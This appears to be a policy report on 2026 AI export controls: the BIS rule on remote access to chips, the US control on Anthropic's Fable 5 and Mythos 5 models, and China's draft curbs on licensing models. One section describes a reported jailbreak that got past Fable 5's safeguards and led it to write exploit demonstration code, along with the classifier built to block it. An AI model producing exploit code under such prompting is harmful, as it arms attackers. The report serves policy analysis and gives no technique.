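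On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The 2023 rules already restricted chip sales to these subsidiaries, but renting computing remained a way around the restriction until 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect.

The new rule's main control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs an export licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips concerned. The National Law Review article on the "new toaster" converts the threshold into hardware:

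| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is based on the computing available to Chinese companies, not the size of the data center. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway provide about six times the threshold, and the 36,000 reported in Malaysia provide 108 times.

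A tenant at the limit of 12 million TPP could perform 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that speed, it would need roughly ten and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. A run one tenth as large would take about a year. The reported Malaysian cluster could finish the larger run in about five weeks. A tenant within the limit could therefore adapt existing models and train smaller ones, but could not compete at the largest scale from a single rented site.

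BIS counts computing across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a physical or digital network. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its rented capacity between linked sites in Malaysia and Thailand. Unconnected sites appear to count separately, but they are much less useful for training a single large model. If three Chinese start-ups each rent 200 B200s in the same building, each is below the threshold, but together they are well above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule is unclear on whether to add them together.

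The control also applies to chips an operator already has. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the server stays where it is. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies must obtain an export licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume".

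### Knowing the customer, and the customer's customer

To show that it did not know of a restricted use, a chip supplier must obtain information about how the data centre operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, whereas before November they could sometimes benefit from not knowing.

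The checks extend beyond the company that signs the rental contract. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese shareholders can trigger the requirement if it trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may have to renegotiate contracts to get information about these ties.

BIS exempted computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so ByteDance could use it for TikTok's video recommendations but not for its chatbot Dola or its video generator Seedance. The same chips can do either job, so operators will need a way to check that tenants do not switch from recommending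 content to generating it.

The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Under the rule's text, a Chinese developer could still rent computing from one without triggering this requirement.

### Which partnerships the rule closes and which it favours

The rule threatens partnerships like the one Aolani reportedly had with ByteDance, in which a local company owns a large cluster and rents much of it to a Chinese developer. These partnerships can continue with an export licence, and BIS says it will consider applications case by case. But an operator now has to decide whether to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips for a tenant it may not be allowed to serve. A Malaysian data centre known as A201 was due to open in 2027 and expected to supply a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report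 cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Its operator will need a licence if the tenant's share exceeds the threshold.

A second part of the rule favours American owners, regardless of who rents their chips. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier files monthly reports identifying the companies, the destination and the number and type of chips.

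Oracle could therefore keep importing chips for a data centre in Malaysia with monthly reports, while a Malaysian company would need permission to import the same chips. BIS will assess applications for the five countries case by case, without the presumption of approval it gives the United Arab Emirates. Its decisions will depend partly on the quality of each government's export controls and how well that government cooperates with American investigators.

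A local company without an American parent therefore has a reason to provide land, power or money and let an American partner own and operate the chips. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data centre operator" ran them. The final rule is less strict because local companies can still apply on their own.

WilmerHale point out that the data centre control has no exception for operators with US headquarters, so Oracle or Microsoft would need an export licence to rent a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP from a site in Malaysia. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that President Trump has also commented on possible restrictions on the data centres American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

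The rule also makes some technology licences less valuable, because licensees will find it harder to have the chips made. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. BIS has removed two ways for them to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in China, one of the five newly restricted countries or one of several others. Advanced AI chips from any designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised now require an export licence worldwide.

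### Early reactions

Developers and investors in China expected the rule to hurt training most. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told Agence France-Presse that the chip restrictions, combined with American companies' efforts to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models' outputs, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, predicted that training large language models and building data centres would come under acute pressure. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, had seen little effect on businesses like his, because few train their own models. Executives at Alibaba and Tencent told investors that they expected Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips.

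These are early impressions, and Chen was describing sentiment as much as measured losses. Most existing rentals could continue until February 2027 while operators sought export licences, so any interruption to training may not appear until then.

Host governments had already begun to tighten their own controls. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for sending high-performance American chips onward. The week before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The disclosure plan was therefore not a response to the rule, but it may help Malaysian applicants because BIS will consider their government's controls. Singapore agreed to keep talking to Washington about Megaspeed.

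The immediate work for data centre companies is legal. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises owners, lenders and suppliers to look for Chinese ownership or control among their customers, even at sites in allied countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also advises operators to estimate how much revenue they could lose if they have to cut off a tenant. A company that depends on one ByteDance subsidiary as heavily as Nscale did in 2025 could lose most of its revenue.

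### What a landlord learns about a training run

An operator that rents out whole servers knows how many chips a tenant is using and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity they use and how much data moves in and out. If thousands of chips run near full power for weeks, the tenant is probably training a model. But the operator does not need to see the training data, the code or the weights to provide the service, and the tenant has commercial reasons to hide them.

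The November rule will require operators to learn more about who owns a tenant, how much computing it gets and whether it is working for a Chinese company. An operator relying on the recommender exemption also has to know what the computing is for. Operators would not learn from any of this whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer had tested for that.

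BIS justified the rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks. The rule limits the amount of computing but does not require safety practices. A tenant below the threshold can train any model its computing allows without triggering the licence requirement. BIS could attach safety conditions to the export licences it grants above the threshold, but the rule's criteria for the five countries concern national security, foreign policy and export enforcement.

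ByteDance and Aolani have not published their rental contract, so it is unknown whether it contains any terms on model safety. Aolani's public statements about its customers concern export compliance and ownership of the chips. A computing provider could require a customer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but the provider would need access to the model or an independent evaluator to check the results. Switching off the servers, the provider's main sanction, would come too late if the customer had already finished training and copied the weights elsewhere.

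## The June 2026 control on Anthropic's models

Five months before BIS restricted remote access to chips, the Commerce Department applied an export control to the remote use of AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that certain transfers need an export licence. Anthropic needed permission to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

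### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

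The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

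On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees were also exempt. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, CNA reported. All the approved partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the control on both models.

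| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, while foreign partners waited |

Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but foreign partners were still waiting for it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on extending access to more American and international partners. Foreign organisations that wanted the model therefore depended on an informal understanding between Anthropic and the US government, and had no published procedure for applying.

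### The jailbreak report

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards). The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

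The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

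Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

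Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had the most to lose from the control, but its results are specific enough for others to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If the results are right, blocking foreign access to Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

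Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But on the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models, although only Anthropic's were placed under an export control.

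### Conditions on Anthropic and its partners

Lutnick lifted the control after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing its models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Anthropic also published a longer list of its own commitments:

- Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
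- Anthropic will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

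Several of these are safety practices, which the export licences for Gulf data centres barely covered. But they apply to Anthropic, not to the organisations that use its models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages of the 26 June letter, none of which names safety duties for the approved partners. Lutnick wrote that the department had considered "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. The partners may have duties under their contracts with Anthropic, which had offered Mythos 5 for defensive work only. Fable 5 customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a condition the company introduced before the government stepped in.

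Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the control if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments because their exact terms are secret.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require an export licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that worry. But it finds no precedent for using the second power to require an export licence for every foreign person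 in every country.

Whether a foreign user who sends a question and receives an answer has received an export at all is less clear. Rozenshtein considers what the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its customers.
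- **Dangerous answers.** An answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify controlling some answers but not every use of the model.
- **All access.** The government could defend a complete ban on foreign use only by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

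Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

The government could reply that a foreign developer can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet BIS's rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive only if distillation is similarly laborious, and it may be much easier for a developer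 with many accounts.

BIS's record also counts against the June letter. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and they are still on its website. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also be less necessary if BIS already had the authority to control remote access.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Lutnick withdrew the control a week later, which may make the case moot. The November rule on foreign data centres avoided this problem by regulating a physical export, the chips going into them.

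### Nothing shipped and nothing kept

Chips already installed keep working after a control takes effect, but the June control cut off existing customers within hours, leaving them with only the answers and code they had already received. Access to Fable 5 also began to return quickly, the day after Lutnick lifted the control, whereas G42 waited about six months for chips to arrive after its first large approval.

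The control also reached further than a chip ban would. American customers lost the models too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, since the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms had nothing else to offer under the same name. Some businesses had to stop work mid-task, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper by two University of Surrey researchers. They argue that export controls used to restrict machines and blueprints, and that this one restricted a relationship between a supplier and its users.

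Anthropic had little chance of replacing direct access with a technology licence. To let a foreign company run Fable 5 on its own servers, it would have had to hand over the weights. The letter covered any export of the models, and export law covers weights more clearly than any other part of a model. Officials would also have had more reason to refuse a technology licence than direct access, because they could not switch off a copy abroad. The earlier worked example predicts no supplier substitution in this situation, because permission for the licence is no more likely than permission for the sale. Anthropic instead negotiated with the Commerce Department and changed its safeguards.

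### Talks, plans and signed deals

Foreign customers had more options than Anthropic did. They could ask the US government for guarantees, buy from a developer in another country, or run an open-weight model themselves.

European politicians reacted quickly. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries could unplug the infrastructure under their control, according to Fortune (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to work with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski report.

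Macron also tried to negotiate. On 17 June he led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners, and he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were annoyed at being treated differently from American users. Nine days after the talks, Lutnick adopted a trusted-partner scheme, but with American partners only. Europeans regained access to Fable 5 in July because of commitments Anthropic made to Washington, and no government announced a guarantee that it would stay available.

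Several projects that people now cite as responses to the cut-off were already under way.

| Response | What happened | Is it evidence of substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Macron's talks on 17 June | Prompted by the control, but no guarantee announced |
| Mistral, the leading French developer | Reported on 16 June to be seeking $3.5 billion from investors | Probably began before the control, and is not a contract with a customer |
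| EU package on technological sovereignty | Presented days before the cut-off | No, it came first |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Launched a £500 million investment phase in April | No, it came first |
| British open-weight model | A group of companies was already building it in early June | No, it came first |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | Released by Moonshot AI on 16 July | New supply, but not a sign of who switched |

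Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, notes that the timing of the European package was awkward because the Commission had to comment on the suspension just after presenting it. The control may have made these plans more popular or helped to raise money for them. That would count as substitution on a larger scale, but confirming it would require evidence of how much of the spending was new.

Claims about customers are also hard to assess. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published the view that European and Asian customers were turning to less erratic suppliers, and that the alternatives included China's cheap open-weight models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. These accounts make a switch plausible but don't show that any customer moved a contract. No publicly known contract with Mistral, the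 Canadian developer Cohere or another non-American company has been tied to the June control.

Most customers also had the easier option of switching to Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available. A company that needed a replacement that weekend could use one of them and stay with an American supplier. Eighteen days is a short time to choose a new developer, negotiate a contract and move software that staff rely on, so any lasting effect would more likely appear when existing contracts come up for renewal. Spencer Fane advises customers to ask for notice of government action, help with moving to another model and proof that the vendor has a substitute ready.

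### A layered strategy and its limits

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading developer prepare for another cut-off by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers within their borders, keeping open-weight models in reserve, sharing facilities with neighbouring countries, training specialists and maintaining ordinary cyber defences. They also advise each organisation to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, or otherwise from different producer countries, and to store an open-weight model and regularly practise switching to it.

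By one estimate, domestic computing for running models costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. By comparison, a single training run at the frontier may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Running a licensed model on domestic computers would count as technology licensing as this report uses the term, and adapting an open-weight model would often involve a local partner.

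A reserve model may be noticeably weaker, at least for cyber defence. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance from those models.

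Countries that host a model domestically also become dependent on chips again. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, which most countries would buy from American companies, subject to the controls described earlier. According to a Center for a New American Security index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index was published in April, so the partnerships it counts were not responses to the June letter.

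The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. By July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones, and the Chinese government may restrict what its developers release. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a hosted copy. This would secure access only to the versions they have already stored.

Their case for diplomatic guarantees has a similar weakness, which they illustrate with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because no American promise was fully credible. That history supports their prediction that the June control will push countries to look for alternatives. It also suggests the search could take many years, so the lack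 of signed deals in 2026 is weak evidence that the control had no effect.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, which may prove an exception. They recommend a strategy for governments, but countries that already follow parts of it, such as Britain, mostly began before June.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Foreign users can lose access without any government order. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block their access to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there had found ways to connect. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered these developers free use of Chinese models and help with switching.

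After OpenAI's withdrawal, Microsoft said eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, with the models running in data centres outside the country. Microsoft sells Azure in mainland China through a local operator, 21Vianet, so some customers could keep using the same models through a company with a local partnership. The partnership was already years old, so OpenAI's withdrawal made it more useful but did not cause it.

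In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported countries, wherever the customers operated. It was concerned that Chinese law could force these customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might distill its models. No US regulation required the change. Like the chip controls, the policy considered the owner's home country as well as the customer's location. When a company opens an account, its owner's home country is much easier to check than the nationality of each person who uses the account.

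Chinese-owned companies had already lost lawful access to Claude by June 2026, so Lutnick's letter changed little for them. Most of the foreign customers it newly cut off were in countries Anthropic had chosen to serve, including America's closest allies.

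## Chinese developers' foreign deals and Beijing's controls on licensing

While American developers were closing their models to Chinese companies, Chinese developers were looking for customers abroad. Many publish their models' weights, so a foreign government or company can use and adapt a model without signing a contract. A customer that wants more help can pay the developer to install a model on its own servers, or work with the developer on a model for its own language. Others buy access over the network.

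US chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train models but do not forbid them from selling those models. In October 2026, Beijing proposed its own restrictions, which would cover technology licences for the most advanced Chinese models.

### Zhipu before and after the Entity List

In January 2025, BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University and now uses the name Z.ai abroad, replied that the decision had no factual basis.

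Zhipu's most clearly dated link to the Gulf came before its listing, in 2024, when Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined an investment round in the Chinese developer. The fund received shares, but the deal did not by itself give anyone in Saudi Arabia a model or the skill to build one.

Zhipu's partnerships in Southeast Asia are harder to date. In June 2025 OpenAI, a competitor, published a short account of Zhipu's foreign business. OpenAI said Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, and joint "innovation centres" elsewhere in Asia, including Indonesia and Vietnam. It also said Zhipu had supplied AI infrastructure to governments and state-owned companies in countries including Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An office open five months after the listing may well have been planned before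 it, so the account does not show which partnerships predate the listing.

It is also unclear what the customers received. "AI infrastructure" could mean a server with a model already installed or a long project to build a national model. An innovation centre might teach engineers to train models or only demonstrate products to visitors. There is no firm basis for saying that Zhipu passed on the know-how to develop a model.

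The case that the listing was a cause is weak, whatever the dates turn out to be. The listing limits what Zhipu can receive, not what it can sell to a Malaysian ministry, so it did not block any sale that a technology licence or partnership could have replaced. Zhipu even sells through American companies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Z.ai among the Chinese developers whose products are available on American cloud services such as Amazon's.

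Before the listing, Zhipu already earned most of its revenue from models installed on customers' premises. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share offering, these installations brought in roughly 85 per cent of revenue in 2024 and about the same share in the first half of 2025. Most of those customers were in China. The listing could have indirectly encouraged this approach, since a developer short of chips has a reason to let customers supply the computing, but the share did not jump afterwards.

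### Alibaba and Singapore's national model

Alibaba's partnership with AI Singapore provides a comparison, because Alibaba was not on the Entity List. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba also provided technical support, and AI Singapore contributed text in the region's languages and its own evaluations.

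US export law did not push Alibaba or AI Singapore into their partnership. Alibaba was free to sell access to its models in Singapore, and AI Singapore had already built earlier versions of SEA-LION on open-weight models from Meta and Google. It had also trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, so it did not depend on Alibaba to learn how to train a model. AI Singapore appears to have made an ordinary choice among several base models. Zhipu's projects in the region may have equally ordinary reasons, and its having local partners while under US restrictions does not show that the restrictions led to those partnerships.

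The SEA-LION case also gives some idea of the safety work that accompanies such a model. AI Singapore's safety tests check how well a model recognises toxic language in the region's languages, which is very different from testing whether it could help with a cyberattack. In its documentation, AI Singapore warns that SEA-LION models have not been aligned for safety, meaning trained to refuse harmful requests, and tells developers to do that work themselves.

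The Seoul safety pledge that Zhipu signed covers how the company assesses and releases its models, but does not bind foreign customers that run those models on their own servers.

### Manus

Chinese officials were more worried about companies leaving altogether. In spring 2025, the Chinese start-up Manus attracted wide attention with an AI agent, software that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent into its products, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗.

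Less than two weeks after Meta's purchase of Manus became public, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, led a security review. In April 2026, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended its arrangement with Meta and was an independent company again.

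An acquisition is the most complete form of transfer, because the buyer gets the software, the rights to it and the people who know how it works. A technology licence would have given Meta much less. Still, the case is not an example of substitution, because no control prevented Manus from selling its service directly to foreign users.

The sale matters because of how the Chinese government responded. Researchers at Fudan University's development institute criticised the pattern of developing technology in China, moving the company to Singapore to wash off its origin, and selling it to an American giant. They called this going abroad "by taking a bath". The NDRC could stop the sale because it had powers over foreign investment, but those powers apply to the purchase of a company and are poorly suited to a contract that licenses the same technology without a change in ownership.

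China closed part of that gap on 1 July 2026, when new rules on outbound investment took effect. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that Article 13 extends technology export controls to transfers made as part of an investment. A Chinese company that contributes controlled technology to a joint venture abroad therefore cannot treat the contribution as only an investment.

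### Announcement 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) points out that in recent years Beijing has mostly used the catalogue for industries in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The one earlier use for AI came in 2020, during President Trump's first term. His administration was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or see the app banned, and Beijing then put algorithms in the catalogue.

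On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 more additions in Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The government would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require an export licence for the other 26.

The additions themselves are not yet law. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis published two days later, still treats the catalogue as a draft. But one part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue replaces it, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register with the Ministry of Commerce. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions. A company has to register before it

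- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology located in China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign person or company become the owner or actual controller of such technology; or
- does anything else that the ministry specifies by notice.

The third item would have covered Manus. ChinaTalk reads it as codifying that case, so that a similar deal in future would need an export licence even if the company had moved to Singapore. That is probably right for technology developed before a company leaves China. But the announcement refers to technology located in China, so it is less clear how officials would treat what the company's engineers develop in Singapore after the move.

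To register, an exporter reports the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and price. It must judge for itself whether the technology is on the list, and registration does not give it permission to export. The rules also cover exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete, so they could affect a multi-year project to install and update a model for a foreign government. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check existing contracts for deliveries still to come. AMD's main deliveries were over when BIS listed its Chinese partners in 2019, but a developer that supplies a new version every few months always has deliveries still to come.

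### Which models the draft covers

The draft restricts the "core technology" of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights); or
- it ranks among the top ten in the world.

The Straits Times says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data rule as a separate ground for control. On their reading, a model with harmless training data could still be covered because of its size.

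The first test uses the same threshold as the short-lived American control on model weights, but so far no model has reached it. According to ChinaTalk, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as of October, a fifth of the threshold.

Parameters matter more for China because its developers, short of computing power, often use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model is large but uses only a small part of itself for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, as its name indicates, about 95 billion are in use at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the calculation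 is

6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (35 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The model would fall far below the first test but still meet the second. A model of the same size that used all its parameters at once would have needed about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the same data.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: that one, its sibling Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Zhipu has none, but its models are large enough that its next release could exceed that size. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also deliberately stay just under two trillion.

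The ranking test is the loosest. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms without naming any, and a model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, training efficiency or safety performance. Rankings differ and change weekly, and Akin notes that the position at the time of export counts. A company could sign a technology licence for a model ranked twelfth and find by the delivery date that the model has risen high enough to need an export licence.

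Under the draft, "core technology" includes a model's finished weights, important intermediate versions, source code and architecture, and methods for making training and operation more efficient. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company may need permission to supply any one of these on its own. A Chinese developer that taught a foreign partner how to train such a model could therefore be exporting controlled technology even if it never handed over the model.

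Other entries in the draft cover AI agents, including software that can plan a task of at least 20 steps with high accuracy or choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools. The draft also restricts some AI chip and memory chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

### Published weights and other ways to supply a model

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 meets the two-trillion threshold, but anyone who has downloaded its published weights can keep using them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need permission to license its weights abroad.

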